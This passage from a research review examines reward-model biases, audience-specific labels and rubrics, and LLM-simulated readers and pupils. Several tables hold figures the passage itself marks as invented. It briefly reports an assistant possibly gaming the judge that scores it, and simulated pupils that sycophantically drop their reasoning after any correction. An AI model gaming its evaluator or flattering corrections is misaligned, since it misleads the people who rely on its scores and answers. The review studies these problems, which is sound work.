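The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change, or measure whether the shorter answers had lost any background detail. The 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%, and the experiment covered one assistant, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

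### Why a fixed test set cannot settle it

Developers often check a bias correction by scoring a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues proved that this test cannot show whether the correction removed the bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer.

In their proof, each answer has three numerical features, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to readers. The original score adds up all three, and the correction removes length:

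> original score = length + confidence + quality
>
> corrected score = confidence + quality

The three features are uncorrelated in the test set, so the corrected score there has no connection with length. In the assistant's own answers, they may be correlated. Training raises the average of any feature that tends to rise with the score. Removing length from the score therefore changes the outcome of training as follows:

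> change in confidence = −β × (correlation between length and confidence)
>
> change in quality = −β × (correlation between length and quality)

β measures how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. The correlations are those in the assistant's answers before this training. The proof compares four assistants, with 0.1 standing for any small positive correlation.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
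|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β | Bias repaired |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5β | +0.5β | Quality rises, but confidence shifts |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5β | −0.1β | Bias relocated, quality falls |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same test set, reward model and correction, so accuracy, win rate and any other result computed from the test set are also the same. In the proof, either a rise or a fall in confidence counts as relocation. Confidence falls in these examples but rose in the experiment, as the formula predicts for an assistant whose longer answers are less confident.

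Lamparth and colleagues apply this reasoning to different assistants, but it also applies to different readers of the same assistant's answers. If the assistant uses its extra words for definitions, longer answers will tend to be more useful to novices and less useful to experts. Removing length from the score then makes the trained assistant worse for novices and better for experts, and no test that ignores the reader will detect this.

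As a remedy, Lamparth and colleagues propose measuring the answers produced using the corrected score. A developer can train an assistant with that score, or use it to pick the best of many candidate answers, and then check the results for quality, length, confidence and flattery. They recommend doing this with at least two different starting models. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere.

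### Crossing the added text with the reader

A cleaner test would vary the added text and the reader independently. Judges would compare the short penicillin explanation with the version that defines its terms and with the padded version, once for a child who has never heard of a cell wall and once for a pharmacology student. The judges could be people, language models or reward models that receive a description of the reader. The table gives invented figures for how often they might favour the longer version under four explanations of their behaviour.

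| Explanation | Definition, novice | Definition, expert | Padding, novice | Padding, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure length bias | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Sensitivity to what the reader needs | 80% | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| Preference for information, whoever the reader is | 75% | 75% | 30% | 30% |
| Assumption that novices want longer answers | 75% | 35% | 75% | 35% |

A judge that is sensitive to what a reader needs favours a definition for the novice, but rejects the same definition for the expert and rejects the padding for both. Showing only that judges favour definitions for novices would prove little, because all four explanations predict it.

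Some evidence suggests that vision-language models used as judges prefer the more informative answer even when it is misleading. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested such judges on answers about images. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than guessing when it was misleading in half of them.

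Real judges probably combine several of these tendencies. A subtraction can isolate sensitivity to need:

> (definition, novice − definition, expert) − (padding, novice − padding, expert)

The result is 45 points for the judge sensitive to need and zero for the other three. Differences between a reward model's scores would work better than percentages, which are compressed near 0 and 100.

The definitions and the padding would have to match in length, position and formatting. Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, and this preference was usually stronger than their preference for longer answers. Real novices and experts should also confirm which additions they need, because an expert who writes the definitions may misjudge what a novice doesn't know.

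Nobody appears to have published results for all four combinations, though such a test could exist under another name. Soumik varied the added text but not the reader. Long and colleagues gave *Star Trek* experts and novices synopses with and without background, but they didn't include a padded version, and they measured memory instead of preference.

Running the test on model judges would take 200 comparisons, from fifty questions, two additions and two readers. Soumik reports a price of about $0.001 per comparison for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so showing it each pair in both orders would cost roughly 20 cents. Most of the expense would be recruiting people to check that the definitions help novices and that experts don't need them.

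## Labels and reward models that specify the audience

To learn to favour a definition for a child but not for a pharmacology student, a reward model needs training data that records which reader each label is for. Developers could collect such labels in at least four ways.

| Who does what | What it measures | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the audience choose the better answer | What those readers like | Finding readers at each level of knowledge | Readers can like answers that contain errors or gaps |
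| Raters judge for a reader described to them | What raters think that reader needs | Little more than ordinary labelling | The curse of knowledge distorts the judgement |
| Readers mark where they got lost or bored | Which words and steps cause trouble | More time per answer | Readers don't mark what they have misunderstood without noticing |
| Readers answer questions about the text | What they understood | Writing questions for every text, and testing readers before and after | The questions may miss the point that matters |

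### What happened when researchers tried them

Recruiting the right readers is slow. Chan and colleagues wanted people without medical training for their study of health summaries. Of 397 recruits, 128 qualified and completed a survey about themselves, and 50 finished all the reading.

A broad label such as "computer scientist" is also a poor guide to what someone knows. In *Personalized Jargon Identification for Enhanced Interdisciplinary Communication* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2023), 11 computer scientists rated how familiar they were with 956 terms from other fields. All 11 agreed on only 19% of the terms, and they split about evenly on another 15%. Each person then tried to define ten of the terms without looking them up. The results matched the original ratings 81% of the time, so self-ratings were a fair measure of knowledge but not a substitute for testing it.

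Judging on behalf of a described reader is easier on a large scale. For *MedJEx* (2022), medical experts read 18,178 sentences and marked 96,479 terms they thought would be hard for someone with no more than a seventh-grade education. One rule of thumb was to mark a term if it had a lay definition that the Flesch–Kincaid formula placed at fourth- to seventh-grade level. The labels therefore combine the experts' guesses about such readers with a formula that doesn't measure what those readers know. The educators who assigned GPT-4's answers to school levels in ELI-WHY made similar guesses.

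Readers can instead mark their own difficulties. In *De-jargonizing Science for Journalists with GPT-4* (2024), two people read five abstracts and marked the terms that they could not work out from context and that hindered their understanding. The computer scientists in Guo's study also recorded whether they wanted a definition, some background or an example for each term. Sometimes they wanted an example of a term they already knew, so a list of unfamiliar words would not have covered everything they needed.

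Logs of what readers skip can reveal boredom that their ratings miss. In *Know Your Audience*, knowledgeable readers who skipped parts of the plainest summaries still rated them as engaging as the complex ones. However, readers may also skip sections because they are in a hurry.

Comprehension questions come closest to measuring whether an explanation worked, but they are expensive. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, paid crowd workers $1 for each summary they read and answered questions about. Of 1,750 responses, 1,346 were complete and 459 passed a strict quality check. The check discarded the fastest and slowest quarters of responses, so about half would have failed even if everyone had read carefully. Among the responses that passed, people who rated a summary's background information more highly also understood it slightly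 better, unlike in Chan and colleagues' study.

Testing people only after they read can also mislead. In *Evaluation of an online text simplification editor using manual and automated metrics*, 78% of people given a simplified text got one true-or-false question right afterwards, compared with 52% of those given the original. But before reading, the figures were 59% and 33%. Both groups improved by 19 points, so the simplification made no difference on this question.

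I would collect most of the labels from members of the audience, and use comprehension tests on a small sample to check cheaper labels. Specialists would still have to check the answers for errors.

### Giving raters the missing context

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what changes when raters learn who is asking. A good answer to one of their example questions, "How do antibiotics work against bacteria?", depends on the user's expertise.

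Malaviya and colleagues took 3,580 questions from five benchmarks. GPT-4o classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information. Three language models then labelled which questions needed more context and generated follow-up questions with sets of possible answers. A follow-up might be "What is your level of expertise in biology?", with choices from beginner to expert, and others were about purpose, age, location or preferred length. The researchers kept the 1,881 questions that all three models labelled as needing context, with about nine follow-ups each. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the follow-ups important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

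GPT-4o created a particular user by picking one answer to each follow-up question, keeping the answers consistent. Malaviya and colleagues then compared three pairs of assistants. Three people or five language models judged each pair of answers. The first two rows of the table show the average share of judges who agreed with the most common verdict, as a range over the three pairs of assistants. The other rows show how often GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash won. The remaining comparisons were ties.

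| Measure | No context | Only judges see the context | Assistants and judges see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 66–71% | 71–75% | 74–76% |
| Agreement among models | 64–73% | 75–81% | 75–76% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini wins, judged by people | 40%, 49% | 41%, 51% | 53%, 33% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini wins, judged by models | 39%, 53% | 54%, 46% | 68%, 32% |

Malaviya and colleagues summarise the gains in agreement as roughly 3 to 10 points for models and 3 to 5 for people. All six gains for models were statistically significant, but only one of the six for people was, a gain of nearly 9 points. People's agreement was low throughout, given that three people choosing between two answers by coin toss would average 75% on this measure, or somewhat less if they sometimes declared a tie. Agreement was higher, at around 80%, when one answer satisfied more of the follow-ups than the other,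 though such pairs may be easier to judge.

Win rates changed both because the judges saw the context and because the assistants used it to write new answers. When only the judges had the context, human judges still favoured Gemini, and their ranking reversed only after the assistants had used the context to write new answers. Model judges changed their verdict on the original answers once they had the context. Context may therefore affect a model's judgement more than a person's, perhaps because models check each stated requirement more literally.

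Judges with context also cited style, tone or length less often as reasons, by 5 to 7 percentage points. The human judges had to mark which requirements each answer met before choosing, and that step alone may have drawn their attention to content.

Malaviya and colleagues also studied which users an assistant's answers suit when it has no information about them. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated GPT-4o's default answers as better suited to people with a basic understanding of the subject than to experts, and as best suited to Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged users. Its ratings for age, culture and income had correlations of 0.28 to 0.65 with people's ratings, but the researchers did not make this comparison for expertise. In the Copilot study by Palta and colleagues, replies were more often too advanced for the user than too simple. These findings can both be true, because an answer that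 suits someone with a basic understanding may still be too hard for a novice.

Expertise was only one of many details in each context, so the changes in agreement and win rates don't show the effect of expertise alone. A version with a single follow-up about what the reader knows would measure that effect.

### Adding the reader to the score

An *audience-conditioned reward model* receives a description of the reader, z, along with the question and the answer. Its score is r(x, a, z), and the loss becomes:

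> loss = −(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(xᵢ, aᵢ⁺, zᵢ) − r(xᵢ, aᵢ⁻, zᵢ))

Both answers in a comparison get the same description. In the earlier example with a short, a medium and a long answer (S, M and L), experts' votes for S no longer compete with novices' votes for L.

However, scores for different readers are not comparable. Adding five points to every score for novices would leave the loss unchanged, because the extra points cancel within each comparison. The novice's best answer may therefore score higher than the expert's without the novice being better served.

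The formula also doesn't force the model to use the description z. If every antibiotics question in the data comes from a novice, the model can learn that antibiotics questions call for long answers and ignore z. To learn how the reader affects which answer is better, it needs the same pair of answers labelled for different readers, with the preference reversed for some of them.

Moderate errors in the descriptions do limited harm. Suppose 60% of raters are experts, as before, and the record gives the wrong type for a share e of each group. Labels marked "novice" come from novices and experts in the ratio 0.4(1 − e) to 0.6e. Novices are the majority as long as e is below 0.4, so L still ranks first for readers described as novices. Above 0.4, S ranks first under both descriptions, and the reward model is no better than one without z.

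The description can come from several places:

- **The user's own statement.** "I'm a GP" is cheap and often accurate, but it covers only some subjects, and people misjudge what they know.
- **The user's history.** Past conversations contain more evidence, though models have estimated people's knowledge from such records poorly. A system like the one by Park and colleagues would at least update the description with each question.
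- **A sampled profile.** A developer can attach "a ten-year-old who has learned about cells" to any training question, and so include readers who rarely appear in the data. But the labels may then come entirely from people or models imagining that child.

The assistant needs the description during training as well. If only the reward model receives it, the assistant cannot tell which reader it is writing for. Its best options are to write a compromise such as M or, if the training covers several turns, to ask what the reader knows.

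### Rubrics written for one person

Several recent systems describe the user with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to test whether reward models can recognise the answer that suits a particular person. Its 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society come from an existing dataset, LaMP-QA, which includes each user's earlier questions and about five criteria based on what that user wanted to know. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. On a five-point scale, human raters gave the first kind about 4.9 for meeting the criteria and the second about 1.5. They also rated the second kind lower for general helpfulness, at about 4.4 compared with 4.9, so the answers in each pair differed in more than personal fit.

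The best reward model chose the intended answer 76% of the time in its strongest subject area, which Ma and colleagues describe as a failure to personalise. In the main test, however, the models received no information about the user, so they could succeed only where the user wanted what most people want. For example, one user's criteria included communicating with a supervisor, which is sensible advice for almost anyone with a problem at work. When Gemini 3 Flash received the true criteria, its accuracy rose to 98–99%.

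Working out the criteria is harder. Adding a user's past questions directly to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn those questions into a rubric, which brought accuracy back to about its original level and sometimes above it. For background detail, this suggests that a rubric such as "explain why the wall matters, and don't define 'cell'" would help a reward model more than a log of the reader's past questions.

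A reward model's benchmark accuracy did not reliably predict how well it worked in training. The researchers used six reward models to train a small assistant, and the one with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best results.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, built a reward model that writes its own rubric. It reads some of a user's past choices and any stated preferences, describes the user, lists weighted criteria for the current question and scores each answer against them. Training had three stages:

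1. The model learned from examples of this process that OpenAI's o3 had written.
2. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for scoring the user's chosen answer higher, and for covering preferences that the user had stated but the model had not seen.
3. The training added more of the hardest comparisons.

P-GenRM can also write several rubrics for the same user and average the scores, then add scores based on similar users' preferences. This is meant to help when a user has made few choices. The table shows how often versions based on Llama 3.1 8B picked the answer the user had chosen in two datasets of real users' choices.

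| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one rubric | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics and 16 similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the accuracy is available without knowing anything about the user. Personal rubrics add about two to five points, and including the choices of a few similar users adds a little more. Those choices are a poor replacement for the user's own, and including too many similar users cancels the benefit.

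Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context*, used rubrics to train an assistant directly. The assistant can search a user's past questions before it answers. A judge model then gives each of the user's m criteria a score sⱼ of 0, 1 or 2, and the reward is the average after rescaling:

> reward = (1/m) × Σ (sⱼ / 2)

When a user asked how many papers a postdoc should publish, the assistant searched for the user's field and found signs that it was mathematics. Across three small models, the average reward on test questions was 8.8% to 12% higher, in relative terms, than with the best competing method. For Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 0.469 to 0.526. The same judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, so part of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that this particular judge scores highly.

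The training also subtracted the reward for an answer written without personal information. Without this comparison, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.474, barely above the best competitor. A similar method for background detail would credit a definition only if the answer served the particular reader better than the assistant's usual answer.

### Preferences are not knowledge

These systems mostly model what people want an answer to cover or how they like it written. The criteria P-GenRM generated include openness, nuance and philosophical engagement. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) tests its rubrics on product reviews, Reddit posts and news headlines, where the aim is to match someone's taste. Someone who likes short answers may still need to be told that water presses on the bacterial wall. None of the results above shows that a reward model can identify when a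 reader needs that sentence.

Modelling each user's preferences more accurately may not help users. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people solved maths and trivia problems with step-by-step plans written by language models. They chose which of two plans looked more helpful, then received one of the two at random. Their choices, reward models' scores and an AI agent's success with the plans each predicted the more helpful plan with less than 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. People also did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had chosen. A reward model that perfectly predicted each person's choices would therefore have done little to improve their results. The study tested plans rather than explanations, but people usually rate explanations before using them too.

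A personal rubric can go out of date as the person learns. *Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026) compares user-specific rubrics with a universal one for 20 simulated users. Accuracy fell by 4.4 points for users who interacted often and whose preferences changed quickly, possibly because reliable evidence about those preferences built up more slowly than they changed. A rubric for a student who asks about antibiotics every day for a month could go out of date in the same way.

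There will also be little data for many kinds of reader. A hypothetical set of 10,000 labels, split evenly across five levels of knowledge and 20 subjects, would have 100 labels for each combination. Using all 100 labels on one pair of answers would estimate the preference between them to within about 10 percentage points, but a training set needs thousands of pairs.

Broad facts about a reader might fill some of the gap. In Guo and colleagues' jargon study, GPT-4 was better at predicting which terms a researcher would know than simple statistical models trained on that person's own ratings. Telling GPT-4 the researcher's subfield helped most. Knowledge also has more structure than taste, since anyone who can explain what a transpeptidase does almost certainly knows what a cell is. However, there is little data for testing such shortcuts. *Explain Less, Understand More* (2025), a follow-up,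 again uses the ratings from those 11 computer scientists.

Reader profiles can introduce stereotypes. Chan and colleagues gave five models facts about each reader, either as a list or as an invented first-person life story. When Qwen3-4B received the life story, 6.5% of its summaries introduced or strengthened a biased portrayal of a protected group, compared with none when it received the list. GPT-5.2 produced no such summaries with either format. A developer who samples profiles can reduce the risk by describing what the reader knows about the subject and leaving out age, sex and nationality unless they matter to the answer.

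The same experiment comes closest to testing background detail. Readers had said which unfamiliar terms they wanted help with, and GPT-5.2's summaries supplied 33% of that help without a profile and 55% with the list of facts. But the measure counts L in the inclusion rule and ignores c. It doesn't penalize help that nobody requested, so a summary that explained every word would score 100%.

### What the missing dataset would contain

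Training or testing a reward model on background detail would require records that link what a reader already knew to one added piece of text and what the reader gained from it. The table shows an invented record for a child.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Why does penicillin kill bacteria? |
| Knowledge, tested before reading | Knows what a cell is, but not that water presses outwards on the wall |
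| Versions of the answer | One explains the pressure, and the other has padding of the same length |
| Version the child read first | The one with padding |
| Where the child got lost or bored | "so the cell bursts" |
| Understanding, tested after reading | Cannot say why a damaged wall makes the cell burst |
| Preference after seeing both versions | The one that explains the pressure |
| Specialist's check | Both versions are accurate |

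Readers should get their first version at random, because someone who has read the explanation can't unlearn it. Pharmacology students should read the same two versions, so that the data also shows when the explanation is unnecessary. For them, the useful measures are reading time, skipped text and whether they still notice the main point.

Chan and colleagues' dataset comes closest. It records the terms people knew, the help they wanted, their ratings and their comprehension scores across 300 readings. But all the readers were laypeople, they took the comprehension test only after reading, and the summaries differed in many ways at once. The jargon data records readers' needs for each term but includes no test of whether a definition would have met them.

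Testing every added sentence this way would be too expensive. If an explanation raised the share of children who understood from 50% to 70%, a study would need about 93 children per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing two versions on two kinds of reader would therefore take 372 readings for one sentence. Chan and colleagues paid about $2 per reading, so the readers alone would cost around $730. Spreading the same readers over hundreds of questions would provide little evidence about any one sentence, but it could show whether the explanations a reward model scores highly for novices are, on average, the ones that help them.

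## Simulated readers of stated expertise

Studies that need hundreds of readings for one sentence would be far cheaper if a language model could stand in for the people. A *simulated reader* is a language model told to read or respond as a person with a stated level of knowledge. To grade an explanation with one, a developer would follow these steps:

1. Give the model a knowledge profile, such as "You know what a cell is, but not that water presses outwards on the bacterial wall."
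2. Ask it questions about the subject, such as why a damaged wall makes the cell burst.
3. Show it the explanation.
4. Take the explanation away and ask the same questions again.
5. Score the explanation by the gain, which is the second result minus the first.

In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) first ran this test on people. Thirty science and technology undergraduates answered six questions about each of 30 research findings, read about the finding and answered again. Their average score rose from 21% to 75% when they read the paper's abstract. It was 80% after professionally written news articles and 49% after posts on X. The news articles took nearly twice as long to read as the abstracts but did not produce a reliably larger gain. The score deducts nothing for reading time, so it leaves out c in the inclusion rule.

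The test works only if the simulated reader starts out knowing as little as the person it represents. The invented scores in the table show what happens when it knows more.

| Reader | Before reading | After a weak explanation | After a good explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Simulated reader | 95% | 96% | 100% |

The good explanation earns 60 points with the person and 5 with the simulated reader. The gap between the two explanations shrinks from 50 points to 4, which chance could easily hide. Soós and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, which divides by the room for improvement:

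> normalised gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

This scores the good explanation 1 with both readers, and the weak one 0.17 with the person and 0.20 with the simulated reader. But on a 100-question test, the simulated reader's score depends on only five questions, so one lucky answer adds 0.2. Those five may also be badly worded, rather than questions a beginner would get wrong.

### Simulated fifth-graders

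Models told to act like children score far higher than real children. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected 71,789 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11, who read short texts and answered questions about them. They divided the classes into two halves, whose pupils averaged 69% and 66%. They then told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might not always be right. The models scored between 96% and 99%.

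The pupils' individual scores varied widely, while the models' scores clustered near the top. Balog and Bakken measured the difference between two sets of scores on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The difference was 0.006 between the two halves of the pupil group and 0.63 to 0.77 between the pupils and the models. The scores from random guessing differed from the pupils' by 0.52, less than any model's did.

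To bring the scores down, the researchers limited how much of the text the model could use:

1. The model reads the text and lists at most four facts from it, without seeing the question.
2. The software removes the text.
3. The model sees the question and answers as a fifth-grader would, using only its list.

The limit of four comes from psychologists' estimates of how many items an adult can hold in mind. A second version imitates a pupil who searches the text for an answer, so the model receives the question first and lists at most two facts. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each simulator's average and the pupils', and the correlation between how difficult each question was for the simulator and for the pupils.

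| Model | Gap: role-play only | Gap: four facts | Gap: two facts | Correlation: role-play only | Correlation: four facts | Correlation: two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 3.7 | 23.8 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 26.9 | 12.4 | 23.7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1 | 9.6 | 22.6 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.7 | 12.9 | 27.1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
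| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.5 | 3.1 | 23.8 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 29.8 | 9.1 | 28.1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The four-fact limit brought every model's average much closer to the pupils', but the correlations with the pupils were low. The two halves of the pupils correlated with each other at 0.90. Random guessing reached 0.41, probably because a guess succeeds more often on true-or-false questions than on those with several boxes to tick, which the pupils also found harder. No four-fact simulator did better than guessing, and the best two-fact simulator was barely better. A simulator can therefore have roughly the right average while missing different questions from the pupils, which matters when a definition is supposed to help with one particular question.

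Cruder ways of lowering the scores worked worse. When Balog and Bakken told two models to act as below-average pupils, the instruction had little effect on one of them. Randomly changing correct answers to wrong ones made the average score match the pupils', but there was almost no correlation between the questions answered wrongly and those the pupils found hard.

The memory limit also restricts only what the model keeps from the text, not its prior knowledge. That was enough for the Norwegian tests, where the texts contained the answers. But a simulated child whose notes say only "penicillin damages the wall" can still explain why the cell bursts, because the underlying model already has information about the water pressure. The simulated child would therefore accept an explanation that leaves a real child confused.

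### Competence leakage

*Competence leakage* occurs when a simulated reader shows knowledge or skill that its assigned profile rules out. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examines it in software that lets teachers practise on simulated pupils. Each pupil's profile specified what the pupil knew and which mistakes to keep making. The study covers 3,339 pupil utterances from 130 conversations, all selected because a human annotator had found at least one departure from the profile.

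When the simulated pupil departed from its profile, it used knowledge or methods beyond that profile in 37% of cases in a first-grade addition task, 67% in third-grade subtraction and 55% in fifth-grade science. In another 8% to 12% of cases, it recognised its own misconception or learned from the teacher when it was supposed to do neither.

Xu and colleagues then took leaks from the subtraction and science conversations and asked five model configurations the question that had triggered each leak. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played those pupils, broke the profile again.

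| How the model received the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new version of the conversation, with fresh pupil replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Asking the question on its own produced the fewest leaks in four of the five configurations. A simulated reader that passes a written quiz may therefore still leak in a tutoring conversation. The percentages don't show how common leaks are in general, because every case had already produced a leak.

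More capable models generally leaked less. GPT-5.3-chat's disadvantage may come partly from the selection of cases, which were its own past failures. More reasoning did not consistently help. When GPT-5.5 reasoned at length, it leaked slightly less on single questions but more in conversations.

Balog and Bakken found the opposite pattern for capability. With the role-play prompt, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash matched the pupils less closely than the smaller models did. The fifth-grader prompt gave an age and left the model to work out what such a child would get wrong, while the model could see the text containing the answers. Xu and colleagues' profiles spelled out the gaps and mistakes. A more capable model is better at following detailed instructions, but it is also better at answering reading questions correctly when the prompt doesn't specify which ones to miss.

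That explanation is untested, since neither study gave the same models both kinds of instruction. It is consistent with Zhang's role-play results, in which most proprietary models stayed within explicit limits on what a character could hear. If the explanation is right, the instruction "doesn't know that water presses on the wall" should work better than "is ten years old", especially with the strongest models.

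### Improving whatever the text contains

A simulated reader can start at the right level and still be useless for testing explanations if any text improves its score. Suppose a simulated child scores 10% before reading, 90% after an explanation of water pressure and 88% after padding of the same length (invented figures). The explanation raises the score by 80 points, but padding raises it by 78, so almost none of the gain can be credited to the explanation's content.

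Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, found this behaviour in simulated maths pupils. One pupil might think that 182 − 125 is 63, because they subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column. The researchers gave each simulated pupil one of three responses:

- *Targeted* feedback addresses the mistake, here by explaining how to borrow from the tens.
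- *Misaligned* feedback addresses a different mistake from the same area of maths.
- *Generic* feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

They measured how much more often pupils reached the correct answer after targeted feedback:

> selective flip score = targeted − (misaligned + generic) / 2

The table shows how often four of the seven models corrected themselves on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Selective flip score |
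|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The models that were best at solving the problems unaided were the least selective. Telling a model to consider whether the feedback was relevant raised the score to 0.14 at most. Several models first gave a coherent account of the mistaken reasoning, then abandoned it as soon as they received any correction.

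Do and colleagues told each model the pupil's wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had to infer which feedback was relevant, and a fuller profile might have helped. They also didn't test real pupils, some of whom would find their own mistake after hearing "try again", so a realistic score may be well below 1. Still, a teacher can't learn which explanation works from a simulated pupil that corrects itself 93% of the time after generic feedback.

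Simulated readers can also do well on a test without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined tests in which a reader sees an explanation of how a program classifies texts and then predicts its output for new ones. The program might, for example, infer people's professions from their biographies. It had misclassified half the new texts, so a reader who always named the true profession would match its output 50% of the time. On several datasets, simulated readers scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. They had apparently anticipated many of the program's mistakes from general knowledge.

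Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly, and good explanations sometimes did no better than poor ones. For one group of medical professions, the average score was 71% both with an explanation that linked "dentist" to words such as "teeth" and with one that offered only academic words such as "Professor" as evidence against "dentist".

The standard remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that simulated readers need the explanation. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut, because the highest-scoring explanation revealed only which category each label stood for, not how the program made its decisions. Their simulators were fairly small models that did not reason before answering. Explanations helped more when the categories were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. An explanation of antibiotics is an easy case,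 because nearly every current model already knows the answer.

### Attempts at repair

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that these failures occur because a model cannot "unknow" something. They propose that designers state exactly what a simulated learner can draw on, what causes its errors and how teaching changes it. The learner should then make the same mistake on every problem of the relevant kind, keep making it when the wording changes, and perform normally on other problems.

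Yuan and colleagues suggest labelling simulators from E0 to E4 by how fully their designers have specified what the learner knows. A simulator described only as "a ten-year-old" would be E0, because that specifies nothing about the child's knowledge. Adding a fixed list of what the child knows would make it E1, and E4 requires calibration against records of real learners. They did not test the scheme.

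Soós and colleagues combined several repairs in one simulated reader. The table shows how it improved as they added the features one at a time. The middle column is the average error in the predicted share of correct answers, and the last is the correlation between simulated and human gains.

| Added feature | Error, in points | Correlation with people's gains |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model answers directly) | 61 | −0.06 |
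| Five types of reader, based on the human participants | 60 | −0.04 |
| Answers from brief notes after losing the text | 53 | 0.07 |
| An "I do not know" option | 40 | 0.27 |
| Probabilities for each option, from which the software draws an answer | 33 | 0.26 |

Assigning the model a type of reader made almost no difference, and withholding the text helped only a little. Letting the model answer "I do not know" helped most, since the version that answered directly never did so. Soós and colleagues also tuned the simulator to reproduce the participants' overall proportions of correct, incorrect and "I do not know" answers. It came close to these proportions, but was still far off on individual questions and showed more knowledge than people had before reading.

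They used this simulator to select articles for training a small model to write science news. People who read the trained model's articles had an average normalised gain of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for people who read a rival system's articles. The raw gains were almost equal, at 45.7 and 44.6 points. The rival system produced its articles differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulated reader's contribution. The simulator correctly predicted which system would do better overall, but its predictions for individual topics correlated only weakly with people's results.

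A developer can also train the simulator on records of real learners. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model on pooled records from many students of chess, English writing or maths. They then trained a separate copy for each of 60 students on that student's own records. The table compares these copies with GPT-5.4, which received a description of the student. *Fidelity* measures how well the simulator reproduces the student's own answers or typical errors, and *responsiveness* measures how often it reaches the correct answer after guidance. Both run from 0 to 1.

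| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Maths | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

The gain in fidelity is large for chess, where each copy learned from 1,000 records of its player, and small for the other subjects, where each had only 73 or 153. A more basic problem is that the responsiveness score counts every change to the correct answer as a success and includes no irrelevant guidance for comparison. The pupils in Do and colleagues' study who corrected themselves after any feedback would have scored very well on it.

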